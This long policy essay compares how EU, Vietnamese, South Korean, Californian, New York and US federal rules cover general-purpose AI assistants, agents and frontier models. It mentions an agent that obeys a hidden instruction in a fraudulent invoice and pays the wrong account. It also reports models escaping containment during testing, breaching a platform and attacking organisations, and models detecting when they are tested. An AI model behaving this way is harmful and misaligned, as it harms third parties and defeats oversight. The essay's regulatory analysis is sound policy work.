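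A finished assistant is a system, so whether it is on the list depends on its intended purpose. Its provider largely determines that purpose, because the European Commission's draft guidelines let the provider keep an all-purpose assistant off the list by consistently excluding the listed uses. Excluding CV ranking, for example, takes it out of the assistant's intended purpose without making the assistant any less able to do it.

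The Act recognises that people ignore instructions. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Article 9 requires providers to manage its risks, but only for systems that are already high-risk. If a provider knows that many customers ignore its exclusion of high-risk uses, that alone doesn't make the system high-risk, though a regulator might treat the knowledge as evidence that the exclusion was never serious.

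If a customer puts the assistant to a listed use, Article 25(1)(c) moves all the provider's duties to the customer, including the conformity assessment. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, and the article expressly covers general-purpose systems.

Under Article 25(2), the original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same sentence in the terms of service can therefore keep the assistant off the list and free its maker from helping a customer who puts it to a listed use.

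Vietnam's rule is looser. Under Article 10(2) of the National Assembly's law, a deployer may rely on the provider's classification. If the deployer modifies the system, integrates it into something else or changes its functions, and this creates new or higher risks, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system. The decree adds to this list a change from the purpose of use the provider first announced. Without that addition, a company using the same software for a different job could have argued that it had changed nothing.

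Neither text makes the deployer a provider or sets out what happens if the provider doesn't answer. A clinic in Da Nang that writes to a laboratory in California about reclassifying a chatbot may therefore wait a long time for a reply.

The argument for moving duties downstream is that the customer knows the context. A laboratory can't foresee every use of its assistant, and assessing a holiday planner as if it were hiring software would be wasteful. But the customer often can't meet the duties. It can test the assistant's answers, but it can't inspect the training data or correct the model. How much this matters depends on the use, as the following three cases show.

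| Use of a general assistant or agent | European Union | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Annex III covers it; Article 25(1)(c) can make the employer the provider | No entry, so reclassifying under Article 10(2) can't make it high-risk |
| Making bank transfers unaided | No entry, so Article 25 has no effect | A banking entry can cover it, above a sum the State Bank sets |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | No entry, so Article 25 has no effect | No entry; Article 7 prohibits illegal use and Article 12 applies after an incident |

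### An assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose the personnel manager of a Polish furniture maker pastes 200 CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best ten. Point 4(a) of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers systems intended for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption for limited tasks doesn't apply, because ranking people from their personal data is profiling.

If the assistant's maker never excluded hiring, the draft guidelines would make the assistant itself high-risk. Its maker would be the provider, and the furniture company would be only a deployer. The company would have to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the system.

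If the maker did exclude hiring, the furniture company probably becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). It then needs a quality management system, an entry in the EU database and technical documentation, including details the company doesn't know, such as how the system was developed and what data went into it. The maker has no duty to help under Article 25(2). The Act's separate documentation duties for models benefit companies that build a model into their own systems, which a manager typing into a chat window arguably hasn't done.

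The company probably did change the system's intended purpose, because otherwise Article 25 would do very little for general-purpose systems, which its text specifically mentions. The company's lawyers might object that the provider sets the intended purpose, so a customer who ignores the terms could be misusing an unlisted system rather than giving it a new purpose. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have high-risk duties for the CV ranking. The Act also doesn't specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, and one afternoon with 200 CVs is less clearly a change than a year of routine screening.

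If the assistant's maker also built the model, the change of provider also moves supervision from the AI Office to a national authority. That authority would first need to learn that the manager had used the assistant. A company that buys specialised hiring software signs a contract and receives a manual, but a personnel manager with a chat subscription may not know that she has become the provider of a regulated product.

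The law is much simpler at the same company's factory outside Hanoi. Vietnam's closed list has no entry for hiring, so the factory and the assistant's provider could review the classification carefully and still place the assistant in the medium or low tier.

Rejected applicants there would meet the law's definition of an "affected person", which covers anyone whose rights or legitimate interests a system harms, directly or indirectly. But the duty in Article 14 to give affected persons information about a system applies only to high-risk systems. For a medium-risk system, the factory must explain how it protects people's rights only when the authorities ask.

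### An agent that makes bank transfers

An *agent* is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using other programs. Suppose an agent reads a company's incoming invoices and pays them through online banking without human approval. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the account number, and the agent follows it.

In the EU, the agent isn't high-risk. The financial entries in Annex III cover credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, not payments. No product law in Annex I covers the agent either. Article 25 doesn't change this, because it moves duties only when a new purpose makes a system high-risk. The result is the same whether or not the agent's maker excluded banking in its terms, and whether the agent moves €50 or €5 million.

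Other law covers part of the danger. EU payment rules generally require banks to check that the customer approved an electronic payment, and to refund unauthorised payments. The rules are less clear about who bears the loss when someone tricks an agent that has the customer's standing permission to pay. Leaving payments off the list is therefore defensible if the list is meant to fill gaps in existing law, but that defence depends on how courts and regulators apply rules that legislators wrote with human customers in mind.

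Vietnam's list can cover the agent, because one of its two banking entries concerns high-value electronic transactions that nobody checks. If a Vietnamese bank builds the agent on a foreign laboratory's model and launches it under its own brand, Article 3(4) of the law makes the bank the provider, regardless of who developed the technology. The bank, not the laboratory, then has all the provider's duties.

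The bank may have trouble meeting some of these duties without the laboratory's help. Article 14 requires a provider to manage the quality of its training data, but only within its "technical capabilities", which probably excuses a bank that has never seen the data. The decree also makes the bank responsible for the accuracy of its classification.

The duty to reclassify an agent also depends on who sets it up. A trading company that connects a general agent to its own account is a deployer, and should reclassify the agent with its provider. Somebody who does the same to pay household bills is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-commercial use, so nobody has a duty to reclassify the agent even if it could empty a family's savings. It is also less clear that the banking entry covers an agent on the customer's side.

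Whether the entry applies can also depend on an agent's settings. Many agents can ask for approval before each payment, and the entry doesn't apply if they do. A provider could honestly classify its product as off the list with approval switched on, and the trading company could later switch approval off. That looks like a change of function under Article 10(2), so the company would have to contact the provider about a one-click change.

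This case goes against the pattern of the other two. A general-purpose model falls within a list whenever somebody builds it into a product that fits an entry. Here, the country whose list follows its ministries and public bodies more closely has such an entry, and the State Bank sets the sum that triggers it.

### A model that finds and exploits software flaws

Suppose two people ask the same model to search a widely used program for a security flaw and write code that exploits it. Up to this point the model does the same work for both, although one works for a security firm that a hospital has hired to test its defences and the other wants to hold the hospital's records to ransom.

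No entry in Annex III covers either request. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in fields such as water and electricity supply, but recital 55 excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The list therefore leaves out programs that defend a waterworks against hackers, and it also leaves out programs that attack one. None of the Act's banned practices concerns hacking. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist cyberattacks, but the list puts no duty on AI systems that hackers use to carry out attacks.

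Article 25 does not help here either. Even if legislators added "finding and exploiting software flaws" to Annex III, a careful provider would exclude criminal use from its terms. A criminal who broke those terms would then become the provider and take on its duties, including the conformity assessment. Moving duties downstream works, up to a point, when the customer is a furniture company that wants to obey the law. For deliberate misuse, only the model's maker and whoever runs it as a service have both a reason to comply and the means to limit the danger.

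Vietnam's law would apply to the criminal through Article 7, which prohibits using AI to do anything that other laws forbid. The article also prohibits developing AI for that purpose, which would cover someone who builds a dedicated hacking tool but not a laboratory whose general model turns out to be good at hacking.

After an attack, Article 12 may also apply to the model's developer. A serious incident includes significant damage to cybersecurity, or a likelihood of it, arising in the operation of an AI system. The definition doesn't require a malfunction, so it could cover an attack in which an assistant worked exactly as the criminal asked. Developers and providers must then fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) notes that a developer is anyone who designs, trains or fine-tunes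 all or part of a model, algorithm or system and has direct control over it. Article 12 is one of the few places where Vietnam's law puts a duty on a model's maker, and that duty starts when the damage has occurred or is likely.

Vietnam's Prime Minister could partly change this without new legislation. The list can only include systems, but Article 9 of the law does not prevent an entry for any system that can exploit software flaws without human approval, whatever its sector. In the EU, such an entry would have to fit one of the eight existing areas. Vietnam's list could therefore cover systems built on the most capable models fairly easily, if the drafters were willing to write an entry that no ministry is responsible for.

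### The rules for models that Vietnam dropped

Vietnam's drafters originally planned to regulate models directly. Articles 21 to 23 of the 6 October draft of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) ("Law on Artificial Intelligence") required providers of general-purpose models to document the models' training and testing before release, adopt an intellectual property policy, and tell companies building on the models about their limits and risks.

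The draft set stricter duties for models with *systemic risk*, which it defined as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that could spread widely through the products built on a model or across borders. A model would qualify if its training computation passed a threshold that the government was to set within six months, or if it had a significant actual impact in Vietnam. A proposed National AI Committee could also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of these models would have to run standardised evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and report serious incidents.

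Four days later, a new draft of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) kept this structure and added to it. It would have required every model provider to assess risks and publish suitable limits of use, with some relief for open-source models. It would also have let authorities suspend a model with systemic risk while they reassessed it, or ban it from the Vietnamese market.

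Under the draft, a company that built a product on someone else's model could not have used that fact to avoid or reduce its own liability. The model's provider would have had to give it the documents and tools it needed to comply. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* compared the draft's model rules with the EU's and noted that companies integrating language models would have to verify their own adaptations.

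| Matter | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models and systemic risk | Defined | Not defined |
| Testing and documents | Duties on every model provider, more for systemic risk | Duties on providers of systems only |
| Help for companies building on a model | Model provider must supply information and tools | No specific duty |
| Power to stop a model | Suspension, recall or ban | Suspension or recall of systems after an incident |
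| Development inside a company | Outside the law if it affects nobody else | Not excluded |

On 25 November, Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that a new draft reduced the obligations for general-purpose models and dropped data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers. The Assembly passed the law without the rules for models on 10 December, two months after the draft that included a power to ban them.

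When Vietnam's National Assembly took up the bill on 21 November, the committee examining it, chaired by Nguyễn Thanh Hải, recommended widening its scope to include intermediaries and prevent risks from suppliers of platforms and foundation models (another term for general-purpose models). VNA's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025) reported the same recommendation six days later. The final law didn't follow the recommendation.

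No official explanation for dropping the model rules has turned up, but the government and the committee gave general reasons for a lighter law. According to *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh Gia, 2025), the committee wanted fewer detailed requirements before launch and a strong shift to supervision afterwards. That advice concerned the documentation and logs of AI systems, but it would apply equally well to paperwork for models.

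In VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, described an approach that regulates data, use and outcomes, which leaves little room for duties on the model itself. According to the article, the law avoids fixed lists of technologies so that it won't become obsolete, and the Prime Minister can update the high-risk list in "real time".

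The government also abandoned the National AI Committee, which would have designated models with systemic risk, so the drafters would have needed to give that job to another body. Foreign companies make most of the leading models and were an obvious beneficiary, and Dinh's report treats the November draft as a concession to them. Any of these reasons could have been enough, and none implies that officials thought the models were safe.

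### Models that never reach a customer

Many AI duties begin when a company sells a system or puts it into service. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

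Under Article 2(8) of the EU Act, research, testing and development fall outside the law until a company puts the system or model on the market or into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's own use in the Union. A laboratory in Paris that used an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants would therefore have a high-risk system, because hiring is on the list, but using the same model to write code or run experiments would not make it high-risk.

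Duties on the model itself normally depend on its release. Under Recital 97, these duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that people's rights are unaffected. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public chatbot might fail the first condition, though it could argue that its engineers would have written the code anyway, only more slowly. Much of the work leading laboratories would want from an internal frontier model, such as helping to design the next one, is similarly borderline.

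Vietnam's final law is broader than its drafts on internal development and testing. The 6 October draft excluded such work if it did not aim to put a product on the market during that phase. The 10 October version excluded it only if it was entirely internal and had no effect on users, third parties or the outside environment, so a laboratory whose agent escaped onto the internet would have lost the exemption.

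Nguyễn Thanh Hải's committee asked for rules on internal testing, arguing that a high-risk system can cause serious technical incidents or cybersecurity risks even when used only internally. The final text covers research and development in Vietnam, with no exemption for internal work. The incident duties in Article 12 therefore apply to a developer in Hanoi whose unreleased agent damages somebody else's network. The developer has few duties before such an incident, because it only has to classify a system before putting it into service, and no entry on the high-risk list describes a research model.

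The law's geographical reach shrank at the same time. The October drafts covered activities abroad that affected users in Vietnam, but the final law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. If an American laboratory's internal agent broke into a Vietnamese company's servers, the laboratory could argue that the law does not apply because its research took place entirely in California.

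There is a reasonable case for waiting until release to regulate a model. An internal model has a few thousand users at most, and its maker's engineers are better placed than the public to notice problems. Most of the harms that high-risk lists cover, such as unfair rejections and wrong marks, can't happen until somebody uses the system on people. A company that had to register every experiment would also spend a lot of effort on models that never worked.

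But that case depends on the danger staying inside the company. In Axios's report, Anthropic itself responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the reports about OpenAI's agents in September are roughly right, models still in training can already do damage outside the company. An internal model has far fewer chances to cause harm than a public one, but a single failure could be much more severe.

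Industrial law deals with this kind of danger separately from product safety. A fireworks factory must meet safety rules for the rockets it sells and may also fall under the EU's rules on major accidents because of the quantity of explosives on site. The accident rules apply even if the factory never sells a rocket. An AI law built on the same principle would need a trigger that exists before any sale, such as the computation used in training or the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

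## Rules that attach to models and developers

The European Union, South Korea, California and New York already have rules that apply to a model, or to the company that trains it, whatever products the model ends up in. In principle, these rules can cover a research model that no customer has seen, or an all-purpose assistant that fits no entry on a high-risk list. Most of their drafters chose training computation as the trigger because a company can count it. Computation does not cause harm by itself, so these rules may follow what officials can measure, much as a high-risk list may follow the fields they already supervise.

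### The European Union

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries "systemic risk", Article 55 of the AI Act also requires the provider to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. None of the high-risk lists covers cyberattack or loss of control, so the model duties reach harms that the lists miss.

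The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can work this out from its own chips:

training computation = chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, pass the threshold in about a month. The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

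The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include results on capability tests, the model's size and the number of people who use it. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. User numbers are much closer to the "exposures" in expected harm than computation is. But the Commission must make a reasoned decision for each model it designates, while the presumption based on computation applies automatically, so computation probably determines which models are covered in most cases.

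Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company commits to decide in advance which levels of risk it will not accept, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

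The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

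By then the Office had a much harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

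In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these breaches, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Lawyers have contested its reach since the inquiry became public (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Stanciuc's sources think the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives them some support, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. The argument is weaker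 if the model that escaped was new and the company had never put it on the market, because Article 55 would then not have applied. If the companies win on this point, these breaches, the most serious failures of control so far, will fall outside the duties that seemed best suited to them.

### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a compute threshold alongside its list of high-impact areas. Under the implementing decree, the threshold rule covers a system only if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses the most advanced technology, and its risks could seriously and widely affect life, safety or basic rights. The system's operator must assess and reduce those risks, set up a way to respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The extra conditions tie the rule to harm more closely than a compute threshold alone would, but they also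 give a company more grounds to argue that it isn't covered.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure of 10^26 FLOP and adds a test of company size. Any developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when it releases a model. Developers whose yearly revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty makes SB 53 one of the few laws that deal directly with models that are never released to customers.

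SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This is a harm test, but it considers only the severity of one incident. A chatbot that contributed to 500 separate suicides over a year would not meet it, even though that is ten times the threshold for deaths.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and both use the same threshold for computation and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

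Both states gave part of the work to existing agencies, so a rule outside the sectoral list can still depend on an old regulator to carry it out. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York is setting up its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. These agencies know how to receive urgent reports and examine large companies, but neither previously had a reason to employ people who can test a language model.

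### The American commitments of September 2026

The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the most cyber-capable models before launch. The order gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

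On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.

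The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on some. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee review by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have no deadline for finishing.

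These promises cover risks that no ministry is responsible for, and they apply to a company's unreleased models as well as its products. But the accord applies only to companies that chose to sign it. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. A company that breaks its promises faces no fine, though Trump called the accord morally binding.

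The federal task force behind the deadlines may produce something firmer. It is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

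| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Supervisor | Maximum penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August; formal investigations in preparation |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, advanced technology and serious, wide risk | Assess risks, respond to accidents, report to the ministry | Science ministry | 30 million won for ignoring an order | In force; fines deferred |
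| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due on 1 January 2027 |
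| US accord | Signature | Internal controls, auditor, board oversight | None with legal powers; a task force follows progress | None | First deadlines on 31 December |

A company with $10 billion in yearly sales could be fined $300 million in Europe, $1 million for a violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea. The company might reasonably treat the Korean fine as a minor expense, but a public finding that it had ignored a safety order could still drive away customers.

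### Is computation a good trigger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work.

One reason is that training gets more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 could be matched two years later with an eighth as much:

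10^25 ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 1.25 × 10^24

The newer model would be as capable as the old one and well below the European threshold.

*Distillation* opens a similar gap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 2 × 10^24, only the large one passes any of the thresholds. European rules count the computation used to produce artificial training data, but that is usually a tiny fraction of what it took to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation to make.

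The training figure also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they have more time. An attacker who lets a model search for a flaw in a hospital's software for a week gets far more from it than someone who asks one question, but the training figure is the same for both. It is also the same when a company runs ten thousand copies as a team.

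The thresholds also cover models that pose no special danger. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the number keeps rising as chips get cheaper. If the Commission keeps the 10^25 threshold, the heavier duties will eventually apply to ordinary products.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that computation is a crude measure, and propose using it as a first filter to identify which models officials should look at. Evaluations of what a model can do would then determine which precautions it needs. Computation suits this job because a company knows the figure before training ends, can't easily hide a very large data centre, and usually has plenty of money if it can afford one. No capability test has all of these advantages. Such tests can only be run on a model that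 already exists, and recent models are increasingly likely to detect that they are being tested.

Much of the European law fits this defence, since a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models and change the threshold. Distillation and efficiency gains therefore weaken the EU's rule less than California's, which does not cover models below 10^26 FLOP unless the legislature amends the law. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature must still act on them.

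The disagreement depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, it makes sense to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Last year's hacking model matters less once software makers have used a better one to find the flaws first. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping somebody make a pathogen, it remains when more capable models appear, and models with that ability become cheaper to build. A threshold would then have to fall every year, and would soon catch thousands of harmless models. Raising the threshold with the frontier seems roughly right for hacking, as long as defenders patch quickly. The case for it looks much weaker in biology, because a population can't be vaccinated overnight, and officials there need tests of the ability itself.

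Compute thresholds mostly follow what officials can measure. They are a decent guide to which models might do unusual harm, but they are almost useless for judging how much ordinary harm a product does. For example, a small companion chatbot with ten million lonely users will fall below all of them.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules would apply to the largest developers as companies, identified for example by annual spending on AI research and development, rather than to individual models. Bank supervision is somewhat similar, since a supervisor assesses whether a bank manages its risks properly as a whole and does not approve each loan.

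Attaching rules to the developer reduces several of the difficulties with thresholds. A large laboratory remains covered when it distils a small model or gives an old one much more computing time per answer. The rules also cover its internal models, security, staff incentives and treatment of employees who raise concerns. Those practices may matter more than any property of a particular model. The White House accord already takes this approach, with its auditors and board committees.

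Its main weakness is that money measures harm no better than computation does. Under SB 53's revenue test, for example, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing because it intends to release only a finished superintelligence escapes the heavier duties, even if it trains one of the strongest models in the world. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but neither test covers a group of ten people who remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, or a shop that screens job applicants with bad software.

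Rules for AI companies would suit catastrophic risks, which for now mostly begin in a few laboratories. A list like the EU's Annex III is still needed for harms such as unfair rejections, which happen in thousands of offices.

### Repairing the list

A government could keep its high-risk list and add a *residual-harm clause* for uses the list missed. Under this clause, an unlisted system would become high-risk if many people used it, it could seriously harm them, and no other law required a check before use. Article 9 of Vietnam's law already has most of this wording, but the decree then replaced it with a closed list.

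Letting each provider decide whether an open clause covers its system would bring back the uncertainty and leniency that a closed list avoids. One way to prevent this would be to adapt the EU's procedure for designating models. Officials would name a particular system, give reasons, hear the provider and allow it some months to comply. Until then, a provider whose system wasn't on the list would have no high-risk duties. However, harm would continue while officials gathered evidence.

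Regulators could often make a rough estimate of how many people are at risk without waiting for lawsuits. If five million people in Vietnam used chatbots every week, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% held there, about 7,500 of them would show signs of suicidal intent each week. Both assumptions might be far off. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the remaining 750 people a week would probably be enough to justify asking the provider how its product responds.

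*Incident-triggered updates* would address a different problem, which is that nobody has to reconsider the list at any particular time. A rule could give the minister 90 days to list a use, or publish a reason for not listing it, once it causes a set number of serious incidents in a year. The duty to give a reason matters most, because when the EU's yearly review led to no new entries, a rejected applicant or a deepfake victim had no way to demand an explanation.

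Incident counts overrepresent visible harms, so surveys and independent tests ought to count as triggers too. Vietnam is better placed than the EU because its duty to report serious incidents applies to AI systems generally, while the EU's mostly follows the high-risk list. For catastrophic risks, the trigger has to include near misses, such as an agent that escaped a test environment but did no damage.

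A central AI body with its own staff would be responsible for uses that no ministry claims. The best evidence comes from the EU, where the AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for supervising AI by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高. Sending requests is easier than setting up an authority, but the difference suggests that a body with one job moves faster than 27 governments with many responsibilities.

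The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it faces companies that can spend more on one training run than most regulators spend in a decade. Such an office may concentrate on the harms its staff know how to test for. Engineers who are good at testing models for hacking skills will find hacking risks, and may leave discrimination in hiring to somebody else. A central body would do better if it published a ranking of expected harms, including those it can't yet test for, so that outsiders could see what it was neglecting.

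The central body is the most expensive of the three repairs, and the other two depend on it because someone has to receive the incident reports and decide which unlisted systems to designate. Listing a system helps only where enforcement can reduce the harm, so a residual-harm clause without staff to apply it would mainly add paperwork.

### A country with no frontier developer

If Vietnam copied the model rules from the October 2025 drafts, it would struggle to enforce them against a frontier laboratory in California, because it can't visit the laboratory's offices or seize its servers. A compute threshold would cover few Vietnamese models, if any, and applying it to foreign models would depend on figures that companies often keep secret.

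Vietnam could instead rely on other governments' work. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so a Vietnamese decree could refer to that list, and regulators would not have to measure any computation. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Vietnam could ask the provider of any widely used assistant to file the same documents in Hanoi and to report incidents there on the same day as in Brussels or Sacramento. This would cost the provider very little, so the provider would be unlikely to leave a market of about 100 million people because of it.

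A duty of this kind requires someone in the country to receive correspondence. Vietnam's rule on local contact points covers only high-risk systems, so South Korea's rule is a better model. It requires foreign AI companies above certain sizes, such as a million daily users in Korea, to appoint a local representative, who also handles the reports that the compute rule requires. The user threshold reflects the number of people exposed, which is the part of expected harm that a host country can observe most easily.

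Vietnam also has an advantage over foreign regulators in testing AI assistants, because it has millions of Vietnamese speakers. Developers do most of their safety testing in English, and safeguards often work less well in other languages. A dozen researchers with ordinary subscriptions could test how the main assistants respond in Vietnamese to a suicidal teenager, a request for a fake bank message or a question about making a poison. They wouldn't need the models' weights or the developers' permission. If an assistant did badly, the science ministry could publish the results, and the Prime Minister could list that kind of system through the procedure that produced the 46 entries.

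If the Prime Minister also listed agents that exploit software flaws, providers and local companies that sell them in Vietnam would have to meet the duties before launch, and so would have a reason to demand information from the laboratory. For payments, the State Bank could tell banks not to connect agents to customers' accounts unless the laboratory supplies that information.

None of this would stop a dangerous model from being trained abroad, or remove a freely downloadable one from a server in Hanoi, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. For those risks Vietnam depends on decisions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Its own officials can probably do the most good by working on harms that reach Vietnamese users through products sold there, such as chatbots and payment agents, and on defences such as faster patching in hospitals and power companies.
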